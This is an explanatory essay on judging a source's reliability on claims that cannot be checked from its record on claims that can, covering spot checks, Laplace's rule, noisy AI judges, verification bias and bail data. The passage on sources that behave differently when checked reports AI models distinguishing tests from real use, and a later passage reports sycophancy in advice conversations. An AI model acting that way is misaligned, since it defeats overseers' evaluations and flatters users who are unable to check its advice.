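# Inferring reliability on unverifiable claims from performance on verifiable ones

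## What is the problem of judging a source by the claims you can check?

People rely on doctors, weather services and AI systems for claims they cannot check, often because the same source has been right about things they could check. Philosophers of testimony, statisticians and, more recently, AI researchers study this inference. A *source* is whatever makes the claims, whether a person, an institution, an instrument, a theory or an AI system. A claim is *checkable* if the hearer, or someone the hearer can rely on, can find out whether it is true without trusting the source. It is *unverifiable* if nobody can do that by the time the hearer has to rely on it. A source's *reliability* is the probability that a claim it makes, of a stated kind, is true.

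Herodotus describes an early and rather careful attempt at the inference in the *Histories* (Godley's translation, 1920). Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, wanted to know whether to attack the growing power of Persia, and he tested the oracles before asking them. He sent messengers to seven shrines with orders to ask, on the hundredth day after their departure, what the king was doing. Croesus wanted to do something that nobody could guess, so on that day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The priestess at Delphi answered that she could smell a tortoise cooking with lamb, with bronze below and bronze above. Croesus concluded that Delphi was the only true oracle.

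This test had merits. Croesus knew the right answer, and the priestess had no ordinary way of learning it and was very unlikely to guess it. If he had asked a yes-or-no question instead, and every shrine had answered by tossing a coin, the chance of at least one shrine passing would have been 127 in 128.

Croesus then sent gifts to Delphi and a second oracle and asked about the war. Both replied that if he marched on the Persians, he would destroy a great empire. According to Herodotus, Croesus was delighted and assumed they meant the empire of Cyrus, the Persian king. But the Persians captured Croesus's capital, Sardis, and the empire he had destroyed was his own. When he complained, the priestess answered that he should have asked whose empire the god meant, and Herodotus writes that Croesus accepted the blame.

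In this telling, Delphi never gave a false answer. But its answer about the tortoise could be true in only one situation, while its answer about the war would come true whichever side collapsed. Croesus had tested whether the oracle could perceive a distant event in the present, but he relied on it for a forecast whose wording he had to interpret himself.

### The novice and the experts

Much of the modern discussion follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001). His central case is a layperson who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe, without the time, money or ability to become an expert first. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Unlike a scientist judging a colleague, the layperson has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough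 to compare with the experts' opinions.

The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a person can lack the reasons for a claim and still have reasons to think that whoever makes it has good ones. He lists five kinds of evidence for this: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A *track record* is the share of a source's past checked claims that proved true, and the conditions under which the source made them.

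Several of the other kinds of evidence depend on someone's track record. Agreement among experts is one example. Suppose an expert would assert a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her assertion multiplies the odds on the claim by four, so a novice who began at even odds should move to 80%. If an equally good colleague reached the same view independently, the odds become sixteen to one, or about 94%. If the colleague repeats whatever she believes, he would have agreed even if she were wrong, so the novice should stay at 80%. The novice therefore needs to know how good the experts are and how independently they think before counting how many agree. Credentials reflect the judgement of the people who grant them, so they are about as reliable as that judgement. Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, and that a few experts with proven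 track records can vouch for many others.

If only experts can assess a field's claims, a novice seems unable to use their track records, because the novice cannot mark their past answers. Goldman calls a claim *esoteric* when the novice cannot assess its truth and *exoteric* when the novice can. He solves this problem by arguing that no claim is permanently one or the other, because its status depends on the hearer's position and on the time. A prediction of an eclipse, for example, is esoteric now but exoteric to anyone standing outdoors on the day.

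Whether someone can check a claim depends on their skill as well as on timing. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), a paper on building spreadsheets with the AI assistant Claude, points out that a beginner may be unable to evaluate the result and will have to trust it. An experienced modeller could open the same file and trace the formulas.

### Three kinds of unverifiable claim

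Many people now face the novice's problem when they use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and that 38% of employed adults use them for work tasks.

The program behind a chatbot is usually a *language model*, an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. *Training* produces this model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, based on examples. A *benchmark* is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. These definitions follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A benchmark score is therefore a track record under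 test conditions.

Some of what people ask of these systems is unverifiable only because checking it takes too much work. An employee who has a model sort five years of invoices and total them by customer could redo the sums by hand, but then there would have been no point in asking. The same problem arises on a larger scale when AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, run experiments and write papers about the results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined whether the numbers in such papers trace back to the experiments that supposedly produced them. A cautious checker could certify 23% of the claims in one sample, with over 90% of its certificates correct, which left the other 77% for a person to check. Most of the uncertified claims turned out to be traceable, so the lack of a certificate was weak evidence of error.

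Other claims will become checkable, but too late to help. Anthropic examined about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, after filtering a larger sample for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests and careers 26%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, which gives deciding whether to take a job offer as an example. Suppose the model advises a user to accept an offer and says the job should lead to promotion within three years. In three years she will know whether she was promoted, but she will never know how things would have gone had she stayed in her old job, so she can't fully check the advice.

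There are also claims that nobody can check, however much they spend or however long they wait. In another study of Claude's users, Anthropic found that "coaching" conversations ranged from job-search strategies to questions about existence and consciousness. If someone asks whether a lobster has conscious experiences, no method that people now agree on can settle the answer.

It matters which of these obstacles prevents checking. A company can pay an accountant to check some of the invoice totals. A user can save a model's career advice and judge it three years later, though by then she will probably be using a different model. Nobody can check claims about consciousness in either way, so a source's track record can only come from other kinds of claims.

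### The inference and its hidden premise

Written out with an illustrative figure, the inference runs like this:

- Premise 1: Of the claims by this source that people have checked, 95% proved true.
- Premise 2, usually unstated: The source is about as reliable on the claims that people cannot check as on the ones they have checked.
- Conclusion: A claim by this source that people cannot check has about a 95% chance of being true.

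The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose one source is right 95% of the time about everything, and another is right 95% of the time on checkable claims but 60% of the time on the rest. Their records on checkable claims will look the same. If one claim in ten is checkable, the second source is right only 63.5% of the time overall (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60). A longer record of the same sort would not reveal the difference, because 950 correct answers out of 1,000 make the 95% estimate more precise but have no bearing on the 60%. A reason to put a limit on the gap between the two rates would help. A hearer with good grounds for thinking that the source's accuracy is at most ten percentage points lower on unverifiable claims can conclude that it is right about them at least 85% of the time, which may well be enough to act on.

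Whether a claim can be checked is often related to how likely it is to be true. People and machines learn from correction, so they may well be less reliable on claims where they never receive it, and some sources can tell when they will be corrected. This distinguishes the problem from ordinary learning from experience, which also involves judging untested cases by tested ones. For example, people expect an untested piece of copper to conduct electricity because other pieces have, and testing a piece makes no difference to how it conducts.

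Premise 2 can fail if the checked and unchecked claims differ in difficulty, wording or prominence. A weather forecaster may forecast tomorrow and a day next month with the same skill and care, but does worse on the latter because it is harder to forecast. For Croesus, the difference was in wording. *Beyond fabrication* warns about prominence, since a judge who checks a few headline numbers in each paper may rate an agent highly even though its other numbers are untraceable.

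A source's competence may differ between the claims you can check and those you can't, even when both are equally hard. A client who reads French but not Portuguese may check a translator's French work and find it excellent, but that work is a poor guide to the translator's Portuguese if they learned the language last year. Language models have a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their performance tends to decline in languages that are scarce in their training data. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It attributes this gap partly to benchmarks that cover a narrow set of tasks and partly to models having already seen the test questions in training. A model that has seen the questions may do well on the test but lack that competence elsewhere.

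The source may also behave differently when it expects a check. A restaurant may clean its kitchen properly only when an inspection is due, and a dishonest adviser may give bad advice only to clients who will never find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. A source that behaves differently when checked may be able to get unchecked claims right and still get them wrong, so evidence of its ability is not enough to show that those claims are reliable.

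In practice it can be hard to tell which of these is at work. Anthropic also ran an automatic classifier over its guidance conversations to look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or give way to them. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the classifier found it in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall figure would therefore underestimate sycophancy in spiritual conversations by a factor of about four, and hardly anything said in them can be checked. These figures measure sycophancy, not falsehood. They also don't show that the lack of checks causes it, since users may press harder for the answer they want on such subjects.

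### Claims that need no trust

Some claims avoid the difficulty because the hearer can check them without relying on the source. If a stranger says that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can do the multiplication. Machine-checked proofs extend this to mathematics that few readers could follow unaided. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier steps. The reader still has to rely on the checking program and make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but can do both without knowing whether the author is a professor, a fraud or a language model.

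Advice and long-range forecasts offer no such solution, and many ordinary answers mix claims that can be checked with claims that can't. Suppose someone asks a model what £10,000 in a pension fund will be worth in thirty years, and the model answers about £76,000, based on growth of 7% a year. At 4% a year, the answer would be about £32,000. The person can check the arithmetic for either figure with a calculator, but the result depends mostly on the growth rate, which nobody can check for thirty years.

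## What does a random spot check show?

It is easiest to defend the premise that a source is about as reliable on unchecked claims as on checked ones when the checked claims are chosen at random. Suppose the employee whose model sorted five years of invoices has 6,000 of them. She can't recheck them all, but she can number them, have a spreadsheet pick 100 numbers at random, and compare those 100 invoices with the original documents. If the model filed four of them under the wrong customer, her best estimate is that it misfiled 4% of the 6,000, or about 240.

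Her sample of 100 may, by chance, contain unusually few or many errors, so the estimate needs a margin. With four errors in 100, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%. This method produces a range containing the true error rate in roughly 95 audits out of 100. If she checked 400 invoices and found 16 errors, the interval would shrink to about 2% to 6%, so checking four times as many invoices roughly halves the uncertainty. The size of the pool hardly matters, so 100 random checks would be almost as informative about six million invoices as about 6,000.

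The employee has to define the pool of invoices before she draws from it, or she won't know what the 4% is a percentage of. The draw has to be random so that the invoices are exchangeable (reordering them would not change her probabilities about which are correct) and she can generalize from the checked ones to the rest. The model must not be able to predict the draw, or it could process those invoices more carefully. She also has to judge each of the 100 correctly.

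### When the check finds no errors

Suppose instead that all 100 invoices are correct. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the model gets a fraction p of its claims wrong, the chance that 100 random claims are all correct is (1 − p)^100. A model with a 1% error rate would therefore pass this audit 37% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate would pass just under 5% of the time.

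Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate p that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. For n checks, (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. The upper limit is about 3% after a hundred clean checks and about 0.3% after a thousand.

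The limit can mislead people who treat it as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent that radiologists gave to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But doctors already know something about such agents, so Winkler and colleagues started from the expectation that the new one was about as risky as the old. They estimated the risk at 0.02%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

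They had a personal reason to care about this, because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three limit was used as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their own estimate of that rate. Using the limit looked cautious about the test, but it made the danger to the child seem smaller.

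### From one more claim to a thousand

A hearer may want to know the chance that the next claim is true, or that all of the next thousand are. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered this in the eighteenth century by assuming a *uniform prior*: before any checks, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that the first n claims all prove true is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that the first n + m all do is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m claims are all true, given that the first n were:

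(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 100 correct claims, the chance that the next one is correct is 101/102, or 99%. The chance that the next 1,000 are all correct is 101/1,101, or about 9%.

The same reasoning works for a finite pool. In 1918, the philosopher C. D. Broad showed that if the first n items from a pool of N are all good, the chance that the whole pool is good is (n + 1)/(N + 1) (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). For the employee with 100 clean checks, the chance that all 6,000 invoices are correct is less than 2%.

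Many people have found such figures too pessimistic. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who worked out the chance of 1,000 more successes after 100 in 1847, called the result "at variance with all our notions" and explained that people usually know more than just the run of successes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative that Haldane, a biologist, proposed in 1932. Under Laplace's prior, the probability that a source is always right is zero. Haldane set that probability to one half and spread the other half evenly over all lower accuracies. After 100 correct claims, the chance that the next 1,000 are all correct is then 99%, compared with 9% under Laplace's rule.

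These answers differ only because the two men made different assumptions before seeing any results. Haldane's assumption suits a law of nature, which may well have no exceptions, but it is hard to defend for a doctor or a language model. His figure also depends on the alternatives he considered to perfect accuracy, most of which are so low that 100 successes all but rule them out. Suppose instead that the only alternative is a source that errs once in 200 claims. Such a source would get 100 claims in a row right 61% of the time, so 100 correct checks barely distinguish it from a perfect one. If the two were equally likely at the start, the chance that the next 1,000 claims are all correct after those checks is about 63%.

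### Why testing cannot establish very low error rates

Engineers face this problem when a single failure can kill people. Civil aircraft were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a program met this requirement. They used a continuous-time version of Laplace's reasoning. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. For an even chance of a billion more, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

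Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the common faults show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

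Other evidence, such as the developers' record on earlier projects, may not make up the difference. If a team has succeeded on all five of its previous systems, Laplace's rule gives only a 6/7 chance of success on the sixth, and the new system may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Strong prior beliefs would make up the difference, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on them. In an example from the paper, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and is willing to test for a thousand hours must more or less believe in the million hours before testing.

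The requirements for ordinary claims are less strict, but the arithmetic is the same. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 10,000 answers, a hospital would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous advice. At five minutes per answer, that would take one doctor more than a year of full-time work. If the doctor found a single error, the hospital would have to start again with a larger sample.

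Some engineers therefore let trust grow with use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving vehicles in stages and makes predictions only for a limited period ahead. The company can be more confident in these predictions as the record of safe driving grows. This limits the harm from early failures, but the public still bears the risk while the company learns whether the vehicles are safe.

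### A pass for a whole document

Many AI answers contain dozens of claims, and a reader may want to know whether the whole document is sound after checking a few of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this case. A document has n claims. It is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with f of them. The reader checks b claims at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. A reliable document always passes. An unreliable one passes with probability

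q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the probability that the document was reliable before the check, Bayes' theorem gives the *predictive value of a pass*, the probability that a document which passed is reliable:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose an unreliable document contains two false claims, the reader checks five claims, and p is 0.5. If the document has ten claims, the chance of missing both false ones is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, so the predictive value is 1/(1 + 0.22), or 0.82. If it has 80 claims, the chance of missing both is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%, and the predictive value drops to 0.53, barely above p. To keep the value at 0.8 or more, the reader would have to check 40 claims in the longer document, compared with five in the shorter one.

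The last column below follows from the same model. It gives the probability that any one unchecked claim in a passed document is false.

| Claims in document | Chance that an unreliable document passes | Predictive value of a pass | Chance that an unchecked claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 7.3% |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 4.7% |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 1.2% |

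So the longer document is worse for a reader who needs every claim to be true, such as a lawyer filing a brief, and better for someone who will use one claim from it. The decline is also much smaller if the number of errors grows with the document's length. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable document are false, the predictive value falls only from 0.82 for ten claims to 0.76 for 80.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents built from FEVEROUS, a benchmark that labels each claim by whether the evidence supports it. For each setting, they built 1,000 documents of each kind and simulated 20 audits of each, and the results matched the formula closely. A close match was almost certain because they drew claims at random and treated the labels as correct. In real AI-written documents, errors may cluster or some may matter more than others, and real readers make mistakes when they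 check.

### When the checker makes mistakes

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to their subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), faster computers had made much longer tests practical, and their doubts had shifted to the "test oracle", the part of the test that decides whether an output is right. A similar problem arises in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If a checker catches only half of the errors in what it checks, 100 checks that find no errors leave room for an error rate of up to about 6%, twice what the rule of three gives.

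More generally, a checker can reject true claims and accept false ones, and the share of claims that pass mixes the two. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. The pass rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 88%, which flatters the source by eight points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the classical correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which runs this calculation backwards:

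true accuracy = (pass rate − acceptance rate for false claims) / (acceptance rate for true claims − acceptance rate for false claims)

Here that is (0.88 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), which gives the correct 80%. The auditor has to learn the two acceptance rates from claims whose truth is already known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this procedure for tests in which one AI model marks another's answers.

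The correction can make the estimate worse if those known claims come from a different source. Suppose the auditor tests the checker on another source's errors, and it accepts only 20% of them. The formula then gives (0.88 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 91%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 88%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem and finds that errors in the estimate grow as the denominator shrinks, which happens when the checker is poor at telling true claims from false ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) says a checker must be measured on the source's own errors, since artificial errors may be much easier to catch.

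A checker that accepts 60% of false claims is plausible, because two good AI models can be about that bad at catching each other's errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent. These models made the same error 7.7 times as often as that, or in about 5% of cases. So when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time. The models judged the same material and did not check each other's work, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many errors a second model would miss.

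Greater accuracy doesn't seem to fix this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. When the researchers used one model's answers as the marking key, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the key was wrong.

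There are at least two reasons for the overlap. Some questions are hard, and Littlewood and Strigini had noted that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Errors can also be hard to spot because they contain few contradictions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions, and found that stronger solvers' wrong answers had fewer contradictions and that checkers were more likely to accept them. Models are especially poor judges of their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

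Adding more AI checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine older models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss on other tasks. They made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts, and the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding smaller models to three leading ones produced more independent evidence but did not always improve the verdicts. Accuracy fell from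 93.3% to 91.5% on one set of cases and rose from 68.0% to 71.3% on another.

An auditor who uses an AI checker can protect the estimate by having a person recheck a random sample of the claims the AI accepted. The auditor can then estimate how many of the source's errors the checker misses. The sample can be small compared with the audit, but the person must be able to find the right answer without relying on either model.

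### Claims outside the draw

A random draw supports conclusions only about the claims it could have picked. The employee never looked at 5,900 of her invoices, but any of them could have been among the hundred she checked, so her estimate applies to them all. It doesn't apply to next year's invoices, which were not in the pool. A spot check therefore works for claims that would take too much work to check in full, but not for claims that nobody can check in time, or ever.

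Including unverifiable claims in the pool doesn't help. Suppose an auditor draws 100 claims at random from a 1,000-claim report on the future of an industry. She can settle 60 of them, and all 60 are true. The other 40 are long-range forecasts that nobody can settle yet. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of the report's checkable claims may be false. She has also learned that roughly 40% of the report's claims are forecasts, but nothing about how many of them will come true. The report as a whole could be anywhere from about 57% to 100% accurate, and drawing another 500 claims would barely narrow that range.

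## What if the checked claims are not a fair sample?

Few track records come from a random sample. People check claims that are easy to check or look wrong, so the record covers only those claims. The employee could generalise from 100 invoices because a spreadsheet had picked them at random. A patient who has never caught her doctor in a mistake can't generalise in the same way, because she could only have caught the kinds of mistake that patients notice.

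Unlike the invoices, the doctor's claims may not be exchangeable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed this idea in the 1930s, treated exchangeability as a judgement that depends on what a person knows. Suppose you hear that two of a source's ten claims are false, but not which two. The ten claims are exchangeable for you if every pair seems equally likely to be the false ones, and the same would hold for any other number of errors. They would no longer be exchangeable if you learned that the last two concern a subject the source has never studied.

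De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of true-or-false claims as exchangeable must reason as if the source had one fixed but unknown accuracy and each claim were true with that probability. Checked claims are then evidence about unchecked ones, because both share the same accuracy. Without exchangeability, the two groups may differ in accuracy, and the record covers only the checked claims.

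A longer record doesn't make the checked claims a fairer sample. Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 50% chance that a source is exactly as accurate on unchecked claims as on checked ones, and a 50% chance that the two accuracies are unrelated, with the unchecked one equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. She checks 100 claims and finds 95 true. By Laplace's rule, the next checkable claim has a 94% chance of being true. For an unchecked claim, she should average 94% and 50%, which gives 72%. If she checks 10,000 claims and finds 9,500 true, her estimate for an unchecked claim is still 72%. But if she finds a good reason to be 90% sure that the two accuracies are the same, that estimate rises to about 90%, even with only 100 claims checked.

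### When checkable claims are easier, or harder

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 400 are easy to check and 600 are hard to check. It is right about 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, so it gets 392 + 420 = 812 right, or 81%. Someone who checks only the easy claims will report 98%. Claims are often easy to check because their answers are in many reference works, and the model probably learned those answers from the same works. Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can mark, which may widen the gap in accuracy between easy and hard claims.

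Selective checking can also make a source look less reliable than it is. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and users check only the 100 that look odd. If 60% of those and 95% of the other 900 are right, users will measure 60% accuracy, while the model's overall accuracy is 91.5%.

The same formula gives the size of the error in both cases:

checked accuracy − overall accuracy = share unchecked × (checked accuracy − unchecked accuracy)

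In the first case the error is 0.6 × (98 − 70), so the record is about 17 points too high. In the second it is 0.9 × (60 − 95), so the record is about 32 points too low. Someone who has seen only the checked claims doesn't know the unchecked accuracy, so they can't tell whether the record is too high or too low.

Experts also affect their own records by choosing which questions to take. The philosopher Alice Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than less able colleagues. Suppose a consultant correctly diagnoses 75% of hard cases and 99% of easy ones, while a family doctor correctly diagnoses 60% and 96%. The consultant is better at both. But if 90% of the consultant's cases are hard and 90% of the family doctor's are easy, the consultant's overall record will be 77% and the family doctor's will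 be 92%. Huang adds that experts may prefer to share their controversial beliefs, because the public is less interested in settled ones. A novice would then see too many of the claims on which the expert is most likely to be wrong.

### What follows without any assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has spent several decades working out what incomplete data can establish when nobody knows why some of it is missing. His starting point is the law of total probability:

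overall accuracy = (checkable share × accuracy on checkable claims) + (uncheckable share × accuracy on uncheckable claims)

Suppose 60% of a source's claims are checkable and 95% of those are right. Then 57% of all its claims are known to be right (0.6 × 0.95). Overall accuracy must be between 57%, if all the uncheckable claims are false, and 97%, if they are all true. But the accuracy of the uncheckable claims alone could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

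The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the claims are uncheckable. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes *statistical imprecision*, which shrinks as a sample grows, from *identification problems*, which remain at any sample size. A larger sample of the same kind would not narrow the range, because about 40% of its claims would also be uncheckable.

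Opinion polls are an extreme case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. Without assumptions about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that answers are *missing at random*, which means that whether people respond is unrelated to what they would have answered.

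One of the weaker assumptions in between, *bounded variation*, limits how far the missing answers can differ from the observed ones on average. If support for Trump among non-respondents was within five points of his support among respondents, his overall support was between 49.5% and 59.3%, so this assumption is not enough to show that he had a majority. The limit itself needs evidence, which Dominitz and Manski suggest pollsters might get by following up non-respondents and comparing the results with actual elections.

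William Cochran considered assumption-free ranges for surveys in the 1950s but later gave them up because they were too wide to be useful, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts. Manski replies that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A range from 57% to 97% rarely settles what to do, but a hearer can use it to work out how much she would have to assume. If she needs the source to be right 90% of the time overall, it must be right on at least 82.5% of the uncheckable claims, and she can ask whether she has reason to believe that.

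### When the test result decides who gets checked

Medical researchers often face this problem when they measure how accurate a test is. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) can indicate prostate cancer, and a biopsy is the standard way to check for it. But doctors recommend a biopsy only when the PSA level is above a threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that they therefore know little about cancer in men below it. The resulting error is called *verification bias*.

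Suppose 1,000 men take a cancer test and 200 test positive. Doctors biopsy all 200 and find cancer in 100. They biopsy only 80 of the 800 men who test negative, and find cancer in four. The test's *sensitivity* is the share of men with cancer who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of men without cancer who test negative. Calculating either from the biopsied men alone gives a misleading figure, because they include every man who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative.

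Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. For each test result, the researcher finds the share of biopsied men who had cancer and assumes the same share among the men who had no biopsy. Four of the 80 biopsied men who tested negative had cancer, or 5%, so the researcher assumes that 5% of all 800 men who tested negative, or 40 men, have cancer.

| | Biopsied men only | After the correction |
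|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100 of 104 (96%) | 100 of 140 (71%) |
| Specificity | 76 of 176 (43%) | 760 of 860 (88%) |

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for studies that give each patient three screening tests.

The correction assumes that, among men with the same test result, those who have a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who don't. That would be false if doctors had picked the 80 men because they had symptoms. If only 1% of the other 720 had cancer, the test would have missed about 11 cancers instead of 40, and its true sensitivity would be 90%. The correction also multiplies the effects of chance. If the doctors had found one cancer among the 80 men, the corrected sensitivity would have been 91%, and if they had found eight, it would have been 56%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* warns against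 relying on such corrections when they are based on few missed cases.

Researchers can also check the remaining patients in a different way. In a large study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had an angiogram, the standard test. The researchers followed the other 74 to see whether signs of a clot appeared. But *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones can make a test look better than it is on both measures.

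Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies. People who use chatbots for medical questions can make the same mistake. A user who sees a doctor only when the chatbot tells her to will learn how often it raises false alarms, but hardly anything about how often it wrongly reassures her.

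### When a decision hides the outcome

In the United States, a judge often must decide whether a defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Some courts give judges a computer-generated score that predicts whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. The prediction can be checked only if the judge releases the defendant. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem and noted that the defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample, since judges chose whom to release.

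Judges also see things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Two defendants may look identical in the data, but if the judge released one and jailed the other, the jailed one may well have been the greater risk. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. It describes a similar problem in lending, where applicants know things about themselves that lenders don't.

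*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studied New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those later missed court or were rearrested. Without assumptions about the 28% who were not released, the share of all defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested if released could be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

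To narrow this range, the researchers used the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge more or less at random. If one judge released everybody, the defendants she released would be a fair sample of all defendants. No New York judge does that, but some release at least 85%. The researchers therefore plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%.

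In an earlier paper on the same courts, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021), they had used this method to estimate the risk separately by race:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate among those released | 27% | 34% |
| Range without assumptions, all defendants | 20–44% | 23–54% |
| Estimate from lenient judges, all defendants | 35% | 44% |

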